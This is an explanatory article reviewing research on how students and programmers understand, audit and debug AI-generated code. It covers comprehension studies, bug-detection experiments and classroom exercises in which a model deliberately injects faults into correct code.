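| What-if | What would happen if the inner loop started at 10? | Each countdown would run from 10 to 0 |
| Extension | Make the program announce when all the rockets have gone | Add a line after the outer loop |

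Recall is the weakest of these measures of comprehension. Asking people to extend the program is closest to real work, but the results also depend on their programming skill and the quality of the existing code.

*40 Years of Designing Code Comprehension Experiments* (Wyrich, Bogner and Wagner, 2022) reviews 95 experiments published between 1979 and 2019. Participants answered questions about the code in 33 of the experiments, worked out what a program would print in 26, and summarized the code in 22. They were tested on recall in only seven, looked for a bug in seven, and extended the code in three. Only one of the 95 required code that the participants had written themselves. Researchers had little reason to study how well people understood their own code while they could assume that people mostly did.

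### A game built with an agent or by hand

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Nishant Balepur and colleagues tested what happens when an agent writes the code. They had 54 computer science students build a small web game and then questioned each student about his or her own code. The students had been coding for more than five years on average and using AI to code for about 16 months, so they were not novices.

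The game was "zic-zac-zoe", a variant of tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board. Each player places two symbols per turn and wins by filling a row or column. The students had up to 50 minutes to write it as a web page, with separate files for structure (HTML), appearance (CSS) and game rules (JavaScript).

Half of the students, chosen at random, used a coding agent that edited their files directly and summarised its changes, which the students could accept or reject. The other half used a chatbot that could not see their code and offered only generic snippets of up to five lines. These students had to write the program themselves or adapt the snippets. Both tools used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. The researchers didn't tell either group that they would be asked questions about the code.

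Agent users finished sooner, and their games met more of the 15 scoring rules. Among chatbot users, students who had done well on an earlier web programming quiz made better games than the others. Agent users made good games whatever their quiz score, so a teacher could not have told from their games alone which of them knew web programming.

Each student then answered 12 questions that a language model had tailored to their program. The students could not look at their code, except for short pieces in the questions.

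| Type of question | Agent | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Recall: which of these names are in your code? | 70.1% | 79.3% |
| Recall: which of these two snippets is yours? | 59.3% | 96.0% |
| Purpose: what is this piece of code for? | 63.0% | 86.0% |
| What-if: what would happen if this piece changed? | 74.1% | 75.0% |

Across the four types, agent users averaged about 67% and chatbot users about 84%. The researchers reported an overall gap of more than 0.8 standard deviations, which would rarely arise by chance (*p* < 0.002).

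The widest gap is in recognising one's own code. Students saw two snippets that did the same job and had to pick theirs, and agent users did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. But this question tests whether a student has read or typed the exact lines, and someone can understand a program without remembering which of two equivalent forms it uses. The gap of 23 percentage points on questions about what the code was for is more worrying. These questions showed the code and offered several descriptions, and agent users still chose the wrong one more than a third of the time.

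The two groups scored almost the same on the what-if questions. One was about the line of text that announces whose turn it is, which the JavaScript finds by its label, for example "status". Participants had to say what would happen if someone changed the label only in the HTML file. The JavaScript would look for a label that no longer exists, so the line would never update.

Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that agent users understood how their website behaved even though they didn't know the code. The first explanation doesn't fit well, because both groups got about a quarter of the answers wrong. The second would be good news for people who delegate, since predicting the effect of a change helps with both repairing and auditing a program. But agent users could be anywhere from 18 points worse to 17 points better at such predictions, by a rough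 calculation from the published margins of error.

Part of the overall gap may be due to the amount of code. JavaScript files averaged 125 lines for agent users and 83 for chatbot users, mainly because the agent had completed more of the game. Agent users therefore had more to remember. Unfinished games may also have led to easier questions, but the gap in comprehension remained after the researchers accounted for game scores.

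### Extending the game without the agent

The students then had 20 minutes to add three features to their own games: another way to win, by taking all four corners; different colours for the two symbols; and a button to reset the game. Everyone had to use the restricted chatbot for this, and the researchers scored the games against 12 new rules.

In a summary model that adjusts for background quiz scores, agent users met 3.8 percentage points more of the rules, or less than half a rule. The 95% confidence interval runs from 16 points worse to 24 points better, so this is no evidence of a real advantage.

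The model splits the difference into three parts:

0.177 (better first game) − 0.204 (weaker comprehension) + 0.065 (everything else) = 0.038

Agent users gained about two of the 12 rules by starting from more complete games, but lost nearly two and a half because they understood their code less well. The remaining difference is small enough to be due to chance.

If an agent user and a chatbot user have equally complete first games, the first part is zero and the result reverses. The other two parts add up to −0.139, so we would expect the agent user to do about 14 points worse. A good program from an agent gives the user a head start, but she benefits less from it than she would if she had written the same program herself.

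The reversal is weaker evidence than the gap in comprehension, because the researchers assigned the tools at random but not the quality of the first game. A student who built a complete game with only the chatbot's snippets was probably a strong programmer, so comparing her with an agent user who has an equally complete game may make the agent look worse than it is. The background quiz corrects for some of this, but it had only 12 questions. The same problem affects the estimate of how much of the difference is due to comprehension, since able students tend both to understand their code and to extend it well.

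Details of the task also helped each group. Students automatically failed the three rules about colour if their first game had no working way to place symbols, however well they understood the game. On the other hand, chatbot users had already spent up to 50 minutes with the chatbot, while agent users had a five-minute warm-up.

### Prompting and reviewing

Balepur and colleagues compared the comprehension scores of the 27 agent users by how they worked. Most students appear in several rows of the table because they changed their approach as they went.

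| What the student did at least once | Students | Comprehension | Background quiz |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prompting** | | | |
| Asked the agent to explain the code | 6 | 63.5% | 69.2% |
| Copied the task's requirements into the prompt | 25 | 65.4% | 66.8% |
| Described a fault and asked for a repair | 5 | 69.2% | 66.2% |
| Turned the requirements into technical instructions | 9 | 74.3% | 68.4% |
| **Reviewing** | | | |
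| Sent the next prompt without reviewing the changes | 6 | 61.5% | 60.3% |
| Rejected changes or edited them by hand | 15 | 66.1% | 68.2% |
| Accepted all the changes at once | 20 | 66.4% | 66.9% |
| Accepted the changes file by file | 7 | 77.7% | 71.4% |

The researchers recommend that agents discourage people from simply copying the requirements. But 25 of the 27 students did this at some point, so their 65.4% is close to the whole group's average and provides little evidence about copying itself.

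The nine students who gave technical instructions did better than the others, although their background scores were similar. One of them told the agent to send "statusMessage" to a paragraph under the page's heading. To write that, he had to know that his program contained something called statusMessage. His technical instruction may therefore be a result of already understanding the code rather than the reason he understood it.

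The seven students who reviewed the code file by file scored highest on comprehension among those who used the agent, and reading each change plausibly helps. However, they also had the best background scores, while the six who skipped the review had the worst. Adjusting for background did not change the direction of these patterns, but the groups are very small. Even the file-by-file reviewers averaged below the chatbot group's 84%.

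The students who asked for explanations scored low, which is surprising because the participants in the Trio trial who questioned the assistant about its code did well. But six students are too few to support a firm conclusion. Their questions may also have come too early to help, since the researchers' example is a request to explain the project before doing anything else.

### Students who knew they understood less

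Agent users rated their understanding of their code lower than chatbot users did. In both groups, students who said they understood their code tended to score higher on the questions, so these ratings were partly accurate. One agent user wrote, "I didn't have to think at all." Another rarely reviewed the changes, although he expected this to be "detrimental in the long run".

They still preferred the agent to the chatbot, and so did the students who had used only the chatbot in the experiment. When they rated tools for future tasks from 1 to 5, they gave the agent 3.9, the chatbot 2.7, and the option to switch between the two 4.1.

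This preference is reasonable for someone who needs a working game and will never look at its code again. It is a problem for a teacher, because students who feel they don't understand their code may not choose a tool that makes them understand it. One student who had used the chatbot agreed that it was good for learning, but asked what the point of learning was if AI could build the game.

### Smaller losses with a chat assistant

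*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) found a smaller difference when people used an ordinary chat assistant. The 35 participants included students, academic staff and professional developers. Each wrote one short Java program by hand, wrote another with the assistant, and only read the description of a third.

The researchers then injected four bugs into each of the participant's two programs and five into a ready-made solution to the third task. Participants had to find the bugs by reading the code. The search measures comprehension as well as how novices look for faults, because the same person looked for similar bugs in all three kinds of code.

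| | Written by hand | Written with the assistant | Never seen before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Estimated time per bug found | 32.5 s | 41.6 s | 87.2 s |
| Share of finds that came from remembering the code | 59.3% | 34.3% | – |

People understood the assistant's code less well than their own, but much better than a stranger's. The difference between the assistant's code and a stranger's is clear. The difference between people's speed with their own code and with the assistant's is less certain, and could be anywhere from 1% to 38%.

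In this experiment, participants wrote programs faster with the assistant but missed more bugs in them. Writing a program took about 14 and a half minutes with the assistant and nearly 25 without it, and looking for bugs afterward took only half a minute longer when the assistant had been used. Each program was a single method, and several participants expected the difference in understanding to grow with the size of the program.

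Five participants said that their own mistakes while programming had helped them later, because they knew where the code was likely to go wrong.

The agent users in the zic-zac-zoe experiment may have lost more because the agent put the code in place for them, whereas Oertel and colleagues' participants had to handle it themselves. But the two experiments also differed in program size, models and tests, so nobody can yet say how much of the difference is due to the agent.

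### Using AI on someone else's code

Programmers spend much of their time on code they did not write. The evidence that AI explanations help them understand it is disappointing so far.

In *Faster but Not Wiser* (Qiao, Shihab and colleagues, 2025), 15 graduate students added features to an unfamiliar web application of about 3,800 lines, first without AI and then with GitHub Copilot, an assistant that works inside the code editor. They passed an average of 4.2 of 13 tests without Copilot and 7.2 with it. Their scores on questions about the application were 52% without Copilot and 48% with it, a difference that could easily be chance. They had already worked on the application before using Copilot, so one would have expected their scores to rise.

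One student passed all 13 tests by pasting in Copilot's first solution, but scored 5 out of 15 on comprehension. Students with above-average comprehension switched from writing code to looking back over it about 11 times each, compared with about twice for the others. As with the agent users who reviewed file by file, this may be a habit of people who understand code anyway.

Most of these students used Copilot to write code rather than to explain it. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, White, Rose and colleagues (2026) had 20 computer science students read code without writing any. The students read six pieces of Java code, each about 30 to 70 lines long, and could use Google's Gemini chatbot while reading three of them. They then answered four questions on each piece without AI, with the code still on the screen.

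Students averaged 3.22 out of 4 for the code they had read with Gemini and 3.23 for the code they had read without it. But they got all four questions right for half of the pieces with Gemini and 58% of those without it, so AI had little room to raise their scores. White and colleagues say that they found no evidence of a benefit, but that this doesn't show there is none. Gemini might well help with code that students can't follow by themselves.

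The researchers also measured how hard the students were concentrating. A small motor on the shoulder or arm buzzed every few seconds, and the student had to press a button in response. People react more slowly when their minds are busy. With Gemini, the students reacted 11.2% more slowly but did not rate the work as clearly harder, so they don't seem to have noticed the extra effort. The zic-zac-zoe players, by contrast, could tell that they understood less.

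The students who had used Gemini still reacted about 7% more slowly during the quiz, when it was no longer available. White and colleagues suggest that these students understood the code less well and had to compensate. The quiz scores provide no evidence of this, and the researchers acknowledge that slower reactions can also mean that someone is more engaged.

The students' comments suggest that an explanation can take the place of reading the code. Most used Gemini's answers as a guide and checked them against the code, but about a quarter read only the answers. One of them said the explanations took longer to read than the code and left out information that was plain in it.

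## What auditing a program requires, and where novices fail

Like the pupil with the POLYGON command, a student can explain every line of a program and still approve it when it is wrong. Some universities still teach C to beginners, and a short function in that language shows how hard an audit can be. The function is meant to find the last zero in a list of numbers.

C stores such a list in an array, a row of cells numbered from 0. In the array {5, 0, 3}, cell 0 holds 5, cell 1 holds 0 and cell 2 holds 3. The only zero is in cell 1, so the right answer is 1.

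```
int last_zero(int array[], int size) {
  for (int i = size; i >= 0; i--) {
    if (array[i] == 0) {
      return i;
    }
  }
  return -1;
}
```

The function receives the array and its size, which here is 3. The variable *i* holds the number of the cell to check, and it goes down by one each time round the loop. When the function finds a zero, it returns that cell's number and stops. If it gets past cell 0 without finding one, it returns −1, a common way of reporting that a search found nothing.

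In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) planted a fault in AI-written code for a university class. The function is meant to find the last zero in an array. It searches backwards, which is a good idea because the first zero it finds is the last one in the array. But the loop starts at size instead of size − 1. If the array has three cells, numbered 0, 1 and 2, the loop starts at cell 3, which doesn't exist.

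The rules of C allow anything to happen when a program reads outside an array. In practice, it usually gets whatever number is in the next piece of memory. A trace of the function on {5, 0, 3} then looks like this:

| *i* | What the cell holds | What the function does |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Whatever is in memory after the array | Returns 3 if this is 0, which is wrong. Otherwise goes on |
| 2 | 3 | Goes on |
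| 1 | 0 | Returns 1, which is right |

The same thing happens with any other array. If the memory after it holds 0, the function returns the size, which is never a valid index, so the test fails. If that memory holds anything else, the test passes. The numbers in the array make no difference, so a student could try twenty arrays and get the right answer every time.

One test exposes the fault every time. The student can create the four-cell array {5, 0, 3, 0} and pass 3 as the size. The right answer is still 1, but the function returns 3 because it reads the fourth cell, where she has put a zero. Few people would think of this test unless they already suspected that the loop reads too far. Some tools also stop a program when it reads outside an array, but a beginner has to know about them and switch them on. Tracing takes less ingenuity, because she only has to write down the first value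 of *i* and check which cell it refers to.

### The steps of an audit

The student should start her audit before she looks at the code, by deciding what she wants the function to do, including what it should return when the array contains no zeros. This code returns −1, and nobody can tell from the code alone whether the person who asked for it wanted that.

She then reads the function for its overall structure, traces a case or two, and chooses some tests. She compares each result with an answer she has worked out herself. If a result is wrong, she looks for the line responsible, repairs it and checks again. Checking again matters even for a repair this small. A student who changes the start of the loop to size − 1 might also change *i* >= 0 to *i* > 0, thinking it has the same problem. She would still get the right answer for {5, 0, 3}, but for {0, 5, 3} she would get −1, because the loop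 now skips cell 0.

These steps need different kinds of knowledge, and a student would not pick up all of them by writing programs herself.

| Step | What she needs to know | Would writing programs by hand teach it? |
|---|---|---|
| State what the program should do | The problem, and which unusual cases to ask about | Partly. Whoever writes the last line of the function has to think about arrays with no zeros |
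| Read for structure | Common patterns, such as searching a list backwards | Yes, for patterns she has used |
| Trace chosen cases | The exact rules of the language, such as numbering cells from 0 | The rules, yes. The habit of tracing, less often, because it is quicker to run the program |
| Choose tests | Where programs of this kind tend to go wrong | Partly, from her own past mistakes |
| Notice a wrong result | The right answer, from somewhere other than the program | No, this comes from knowing the problem |
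| Locate the fault | How each line affects the result | Yes for her own program, less for someone else's |
| Repair it | How to express the change in code | Yes |
| Check again | What else the change could affect | Partly, if an earlier repair has gone wrong |

Nobody seems to have tested the last column step by step. It is an inference, based partly on the children in Klahr and Carver's early Logo courses, who wrote programs but debugged badly. If it is roughly right, a student who delegates mainly misses practice in reading, tracing and repairing programs. Writing everything by hand would give her that practice, but it wouldn't reliably teach her to choose good tests or to doubt a program that seems to work.

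### Saying what the program should do

Beginners already have trouble with the specification. In *Understanding Student Perceptions, Mistakes, and Debugging Approaches*, Pădurean, Blake and colleagues (2026) gave the last-zero task and five others to more than 900 students in a first C course in 2024. The students saw each task only as example inputs and outputs. They worked out the rule and described it to GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, which wrote the code.

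The researchers examined 243 first prompts that had produced incorrect code for the last-zero task. About 89% did not properly describe what the function should return, and 80% did not properly explain what it should do. A student who asks for "the position of the zero", for example, does not specify which zero she means when there are several.

These prompts all failed, so they make the class look worse than it was. Of the students who wrote them, 98% eventually got a working program. But the website ran tests that the researchers had prepared, and showed the students which ones failed. A student at home has no such tests. If she has misunderstood the rule, she would judge the program against her misunderstanding and might well approve it.

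Novices may find it easier to object that AI output is not what they wanted than to find an error in it. *Beyond Correctness* (Shakiba and Chaffey, 2026) examines journals in which 145 first-year software engineering students recorded 962 exchanges with AI. The course used tools that need little conventional programming, and students mostly worked on requirements, interface designs and prototypes, so the study provides evidence about how novices supervise AI in general but little about program code.

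The students described 172 occasions when they stepped in. In 74.4% of these, the AI's output didn't suit the project, for instance because it was too generic or went beyond what they planned to build. Only 16.9% involved an error.

Students rated 82.2% of all outputs as perfect. Nobody checked those ratings independently, so the number of errors is unknown. "Perfect" was also the rating that took the least work, because students had to describe what they had done about an output only if they rated it as flawed.

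### Code that looks right

*How undergraduate physics students use generative AI for computational modeling* (Fredly, Odden and Zwickl, 2026) reports interviews with 19 students at the University of Oslo in autumn 2024. The students had just written programs to model something of their own choice, such as whether a fish would survive in a microwave oven. Everyone who had generated code with AI said they had inspected it. Apart from running the code, the most common method was to glance over it for the parts they expected and see whether it "looked right".

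This is a reasonable first check, and it catches some mistakes. One student who asked for the magnetic field of a ring saw that ChatGPT had given him code for an electric field. But the faulty last-zero function, which is only missing a "− 1", would probably pass because it has a loop that runs backwards, a comparison with zero and a sensible answer for when there is no zero.

Most of the students also compared the program's results with theory, published values or their own intuition. Physics students have an advantage here because they often know roughly what the answer should be before they run anything, but this doesn't help when their physics is wrong. One student, who was modelling a fusion reactor, kept asking ChatGPT why the code didn't work, and eventually found that he and his partner had left out a type of field that was described on Wikipedia.

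A few students admitted using code they didn't fully understand. One had ChatGPT translate a complex program from C++ into Python and trusted that it had translated the program correctly, even the parts that used mathematics he couldn't follow. The students who inspected code closely didn't generate much of it. Fredly and colleagues had to rely on volunteers' memories of what they had done, so the interviews are better evidence of what such checking is like than of how common it is.

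In *I Would Have Written My Code Differently*, Zi, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how well beginners trace AI-written code. They recruited 32 students who had completed one introductory Python course and gave each five short functions written by Meta's Code Llama. Half the functions were faulty. For each function, students first read a description of the task and predicted what a correct program would return for three inputs. They then read the code and predicted what it would actually return for the same inputs.

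One task was to reverse each word in a list and then sort the list alphabetically. Given "pots" and "tap", a correct program produces "stop" and "pat", then sorts them into "pat", "stop". A faulty version reversed the words again after sorting, so it returned "tap", "pots". A student who thinks about the task instead of reading the code will answer "pat", "stop".

Students made this kind of mistake often. Across the 160 attempts, they got all three predictions right 59.3% of the time for the description, but only 32.5% of the time for the code. Even when they had clearly understood the description, they failed on the code 58% of the time. Of the 32 students, 29 gave the intended output at least once for code that would have returned something else, although the researchers had reminded them that the code might be faulty. Only three said they had assumed it would work.

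Some of these answers may have been guesses by students who couldn't read the code, since 18 students reported seeing unfamiliar Python features. Zi and colleagues also found that students did much better on the correct functions than on the faulty ones, but this is hard to interpret because a student who ignores a correct function and gives the intended output will get full marks.

The students never had to say whether a function was correct, so the low scores don't measure how many faults they would have missed. Half of them reported at least one case where they could tell that the code was wrong but couldn't work out what it would return. Ten of these 16 could say exactly where the code differed from the description. The other six knew there was a bug but couldn't connect it to what the program was supposed to do.

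### Telling faulty code from correct code

To measure detection properly, an experimenter has to mix correct and faulty programs without saying which are which, and count false alarms as well as the faults participants find. Otherwise a participant could get a perfect score by rejecting every program. If the experimenter tells participants that a program is faulty, or shows them a failed test, their task becomes locating and repairing the fault. No published experiment seems to have properly measured how well beginners detect faults in whole AI-written programs.

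The closest study, *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026), tested more experienced people on smaller pieces of code. Its participants were 86 Python programmers, about two-thirds of them professional developers. An assertion is a line of code that states something that must be true and stops the program if it isn't. For the last-zero function, an assertion might state that if the answer isn't −1, the cell with that number holds a zero. Programmers can use assertions to check a program automatically, but only if the assertions are right.

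Each participant saw up to ten short functions, each with an assertion written by a language model, and judged whether the assertion was correct. About half of the assertions were incorrect. Participants accepted 73.9% of the correct assertions but rejected only 49.0% of the incorrect ones. They still rejected incorrect assertions nearly twice as often as correct ones, so they were not simply guessing.

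The hardest example involved a function that returns the numbers two lists have in common, each only once. For {1, 1, 2} and {1, 4}, the correct answer is {1}, but the incorrect assertion required {1, 1} because it did not remove repeats from the first list. Only 10% of the people who saw the assertion noticed the error. Like the last-zero fault, this error has no effect in many ordinary cases, and a reader has to think of a list with a repeated number to see it.

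These rates would be less useful in practice than they sound, because most of a good model's output is correct. Suppose a programmer reviews 1,000 assertions, 100 of them incorrect, and judges them as accurately as the participants did.

| | Accepts | Rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 900 correct assertions | 665 | 235 |
| 100 incorrect assertions | 51 | 49 |

She rejects 284 assertions, and 235 of these are false alarms. Of the 716 she accepts, 51 are incorrect, so her review reduces the share of incorrect assertions only from 10% to about 7%. She might raise fewer false alarms once she learned that most assertions are correct, but she would probably also miss more faults.

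Kaufman and colleagues found no evidence that people with more programming experience judged more accurately. This fits the idea that writing code for years does not automatically teach people to find faults in it. The result does not show that beginners would do as well, because all the participants could read Python.

People who can't read code have to rely on an explanation of it. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, showed ten people in marketing, sales and similar jobs an AI's account of how it had analysed some sales data, without the code. Each of the eight analyses had at least one flaw. The researchers warned participants before every task that the AI often makes mistakes, and offered a bonus to those who did best. Participants found a variety of real flaws, but there was no flaw that everyone noticed, and they all missed some that could have led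 to bad decisions. They also raised some false alarms. One participant complained about how the AI had divided the data for testing, although it had followed normal practice.

Noticing some of the flaws required no technical knowledge. In one task, the AI had to work out how much sales would rise at the best price between $800 and $1,200, but it tried only $1,000. Anyone who compared the request with the answer could have seen this, and five of the ten did. Virk and Liu then tested new participants with the same kind of explanation divided into clear steps, and eight out of nine noticed the flaw. When the explanation also listed alternatives to each step, only four out of nine did, perhaps because there was more technical detail to read. The groups were very small, and the clearer steps made a large difference only for this flaw.

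A model's explanation can also make people more confident without helping them. Kaufman and colleagues added comments to some of the assertions, but these did not improve people's judgements overall, even when the comments were accurate. People did worst when a comment left out one of the assertion's conditions. They were right 54.3% of the time with such a comment and 62.7% with no comment. That difference could be chance, but they also felt significantly more confident. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites earlier experiments, on AI advice in general, in which explanations made people rely on the AI more whether or not it was right.

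A student who asks a model to explain the last-zero function might read that it "starts at the end of the array and works backwards". That accurately describes the correct version, but it would also reassure her about the faulty one unless she asked which cell counts as the end.

### Pasting the error back

When something has visibly gone wrong, many novices ask the model for a repair without looking for the cause. Rahe and Maalej (2025), in *How Do Programming Students Use Generative AI?*, observed this in a study of 37 students from a first programming course in late 2023. The students had to make a given program fail in a particular way and then protect it against that failure. They could use a chatbot based on GPT-3.5, but the researchers had designed the first part so that the chatbot would usually get it wrong. Only 8.8% of the chatbot's 80 attempts at that part were correct.

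Most of the 23 students who used the chatbot eventually asked it for a complete solution. Many then repeatedly submitted its code, saw it fail and asked for another version. When students changed their programs after consulting the chatbot, 54.3% of the new versions matched its code except for trivial details. Two students each asked for a repair 13 times. Only two of the 177 messages included a request to explain an answer that had turned out to be wrong.

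*Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) mentions an even longer case from earlier research, in which a non-professional vibe coder pasted in 31 error messages in a row.

The students who described the last-zero task and others to GPT-4o mini used a wider range of strategies. Pădurean and colleagues analysed what 174 of them wrote about dealing with incorrect code. Students most often said they clarified their prompt, and many said they went back to the problem description. Fewer said they traced the code or studied the failed tests, and some just pasted the test results into the next prompt. They had little reason to trace the code, because the website did not let them edit it. Clarifying the prompt also made sense, because so many of the faults came from incomplete descriptions.

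Pasting errors back into the model works much better now than in 2023. A current model would probably solve Rahe and Maalej's exercise on the first attempt. If a student told it that the last-zero function had returned 3 instead of 1, it would almost certainly find the fault.

A learner has to notice a problem before she can report it to the model. If her program reads past the end of an array and the memory there happens to hold a value that gives the right answer, she sees neither an error message nor a wrong answer. She might still ask the model to review the code, but only if she thinks to doubt it. As models get better at repairs, noticing problems becomes a larger part of what the learner has to contribute, and it is the part researchers have measured least.

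### The illusion of competence

Students can also be wrong about how well they are doing. In 2024 James Prather and colleagues studied 21 novices solving a programming task with AI. According to Zi and colleagues' summary of the results, 20 completed the task, but those who had struggled overrated their problem-solving ability. Prather and colleagues called this an "illusion of competence".

Later work suggests that the problem is not limited to novices. Kaufman and colleagues asked participants to rate their confidence in each judgement, and the average was about 4 out of 5 whether the judgement was right or wrong. Participants took about 123 seconds when they correctly rejected an incorrect assertion and about 97 seconds when they wrongly accepted one. They felt about as sure of quick approvals as of slow rejections, although the quick approvals deserved less confidence.

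In their journals, Shakiba and Chaffey's students rated their confidence in judging an output 0.43 points lower on a five-point scale when they thought it had minor flaws. Someone who has found one problem may wonder what else is wrong. A student who overlooks a flaw is therefore likely to feel more confident than one who finds it.

The students who built a game with a coding agent seem to be an exception, because they knew they understood their code less well than the students who wrote more of it themselves. Perhaps people can tell when they haven't read something but not when they have misread it. If so, the illusion would be strongest among learners who look at the code and think it looks right.

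General warnings are unlikely to be enough. The 162 respondents to the *From Prompting to Verification* survey had similar views of the quality and weaknesses of AI-generated code, whatever their experience. But the less experienced respondents relied more on asking the AI for another attempt and had more difficulty understanding the code when something went wrong. Zi and colleagues' students and Virk and Liu's participants missed faults even after explicit warnings.

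Having people commit to an answer first may work better. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* cites an experiment in which people relied less on incorrect AI advice when they had to engage with the task before seeing the advice, although this took more effort. For the last-zero function, a student could write down which cell the loop should check first before she reads the model's code. She would then see that her answer, 2, differs from the 3 in her trace.

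## Exercises that make learners debug the model's code

Students have little reason to read a model's code if it always works. Current models still make mistakes on professional work, but they make few on beginners' exercises because those are so easy. A teacher who wants students to practise auditing therefore has to supply code with bugs in it, or ask for something besides a working program.

### Planting faults in correct code

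Pădurean and colleagues supplied the faults in the first-year C course that the broken last-zero function comes from. In a week-long lab at the University of Auckland in 2025, students solved programming tasks on a website by describing them to GPT-4o mini. The website handled each request in four steps:

1. The model writes a C function from the student's description.
2. The website runs the function against hidden tests. If it fails, the student gets it unchanged. The researchers call this a natural bug.
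3. If it passes, the website sends it back to the same model with instructions to add a realistic fault. The model writes five faulty versions.
4. The website tests these and gives the student the first one that compiles but fails a test. This is an injected bug. If none of the five qualifies, she gets the correct function.

The student can run the code, see which tests fail, and then edit it or send another prompt. But every new answer goes through the same steps, so the new code usually has another fault. She normally has to repair the code herself to finish the task.

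The injected bugs were mostly tiny. One task was to count the negative numbers in an array, where a common bug changed `count++`, which adds 1, to `count += 2`. For {3, −1, −4}, the function then returns 4 instead of 2. In a sorting task, the model reversed a "greater than" sign, so the numbers came out in the wrong order.

The data cover 917 students and 2,636 sessions, where a session is one student's work on one task. Students responded to faulty code 6,071 times. The table shows how they responded when the first code they received in a session was faulty.

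| | Injected bug | Natural bug |
|---|---|---|
| Edited the code first | 67.6% | 45.4% |
| Sent another prompt first | 31.5% | 51.7% |
| Succeeded immediately, all responses | 89.9% | 51.2% |
| Succeeded immediately after editing | 92.2% | 63.3% |
| Succeeded immediately after prompting | 87.7% | 43.3% |
| Median size of an edit | 4 characters | 24 characters |

As the researchers hoped, students who met an injected bug tended to go into the code and make a small repair, such as changing `size` to `size - 1`.

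Pădurean and colleagues say their success rates are not a causal comparison of the two kinds of bug, because students with an injected bug had an advantage. When a student wrote a new prompt, the researchers counted a success if the model's next function was correct before the website added a fault. A student with an injected bug had already written a prompt that produced correct code, which helps explain why her next one usually did too. Editing was also easier after an injected bug, because the rest of the function worked.

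The mix of tasks also differed between natural and injected bugs. On binary addition, the hardest task, 93% of students' first responses were to natural bugs and 4% to injected ones, so the natural-bug results include more of the difficult work. Within individual tasks, students clearly edited more after injected bugs only on the two most popular, counting negatives and finding the last zero. The difference in immediate success held on four of the five tasks, and the fifth had too few injected bugs to tell.

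Natural bugs, by contrast, gave students practice at repairing their specifications. In a sample of the prompts they sent after a first natural bug, 31% corrected the function's signature (its name, inputs and type of result) and 28% extended the description of the task. Together, the two kinds of bug therefore cover more of the building loop than either would alone.

About 52% of students agreed that the bugs were easy to find and fix, and 64% said they understood their own code better than the model's. One compared the exercise to chess puzzles, which train players to spot tactics in real games. Another liked seeing bugs other than the ones they always made, which students can't easily do by writing their own programs. But one student, even after learning that the mistakes were deliberate, suggested that AI systems in general give wrong answers to keep people prompting. Teachers who use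 injected bugs should probably also tell students how often the model makes mistakes on its own.

### What the injected bugs leave out

The exercise gave students practice at locating and repairing faults, but hardly any at noticing them. The instructions warned students that the model was likely to make mistakes, and failed tests showed them when it had. The code was faulty in about 93% of the cases where students responded to code, so a student who assumed every program was wrong would have done very well.

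The website also showed students only faults that its tests could catch. This was necessary to ensure that each program had a fault, but it meant students never saw a program that passed every test and was still wrong. Careful readers are most useful for such programs outside the classroom.

The study also can't show that students learned to debug, because every student got the injected bugs, so there was no control group, and nobody tested the students later on new programs. Pădurean and colleagues suggest an experiment that injects bugs for only some students, or varies how often bugs are injected. Varying the rate seems especially worthwhile. If half the programs were correct and the website hid the test results until students gave a verdict, they would have to do a whole audit, including deciding whether anything needs fixing.

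### Other steps a learner can take back

Several other exercises let the model write the code and give a different part of the work to the learner.

| Exercise | Step of the building loop it restores | Who or what reveals a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Injected bugs | Diagnosing and repairing | Hidden tests |
| Prompt Problems | Expressing the intention, in English instead of code | Hidden tests |
| Explaining code | Part of diagnosing, since the learner has to work out what the code does | Nothing, unless the teacher adds a fault |
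| Teaching an AI learner | Seeing the gap, by choosing tests, and diagnosing | The learner's tests, though she knows there is a fault |
| AI review of students' code | Repairing | The AI reviewer |
| Labs graded on concepts | Judging and interpreting the result | The learner |

Prompt Problems are the best studied of these exercises. The student sees a picture showing examples of a program's inputs and outputs, with no text to copy into a prompt. She works out the rule, describes it to a model, and passes if the model's code passes the tests. Prather, Denny and colleagues used Prompt Problems in a first-year Python course in 2023 (*Interactions with Prompt Problems*, 2024). Students could read the code but not change it, because the researchers wanted them to compare it with the failed test and then improve their descriptions.

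Of the 202 students who tried the first problem, 118 solved it, 32 of them at the first attempt. Of the 80 students who tried the last problem, which was harder, 60 solved it, but only five at the first attempt, and the average student submitted nearly eight prompts. Many of those who gave up may have had other priorities, since the exercises were worth about 0.2% of the course grade.

Some students succeeded without describing what the function should do. One problem was to return the first letter of each word as a capital, and one student solved it with the prompt "Write me a Python function called initials(words)", because the name was enough for the model to produce correct code. Another student sent 30 prompts for a different problem, most of them trying new function names, and never solved it. A student can pass a Prompt Problem with a lucky phrase, and stronger models will produce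 correct code from vaguer prompts, so teachers will need problems whose rules are hard to guess.

A Prompt Problem also gives students little practice at repairing code. Pădurean and colleagues studied a 2024 course that used this format, and some students complained that they couldn't edit the model's code. Students agreed, with an average rating of 3.8 out of 5, that describing the problems was easier than programming them. That suits a teacher who wants them to concentrate on what a program should do, but it also suggests that the exercise leaves out some of the hard parts of programming.

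### Explaining the code before using it

Teachers have long asked beginners to explain the purpose of a piece of code in plain English, but the answers take a long time to mark. *Explaining Code with a Purpose* (Denny, 2024) proposed giving each explanation to a language model and asking it to write the code described. The explanation counts as good enough if the new code behaves like the original.

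Having a model write code from a student's explanation of a function could expose a common auditing mistake if the original function were faulty. Suppose a student reads a function that is meant to count negative numbers but adds 2 for each one, and she explains that it counts the negatives. The model writes a function that does count them, which returns 2 for {3, −1, −4} while the original returns 4. She then finds out that she described what the programmer meant instead of what the code does. Students often made this mistake when they traced faulty functions written by Code Llama.

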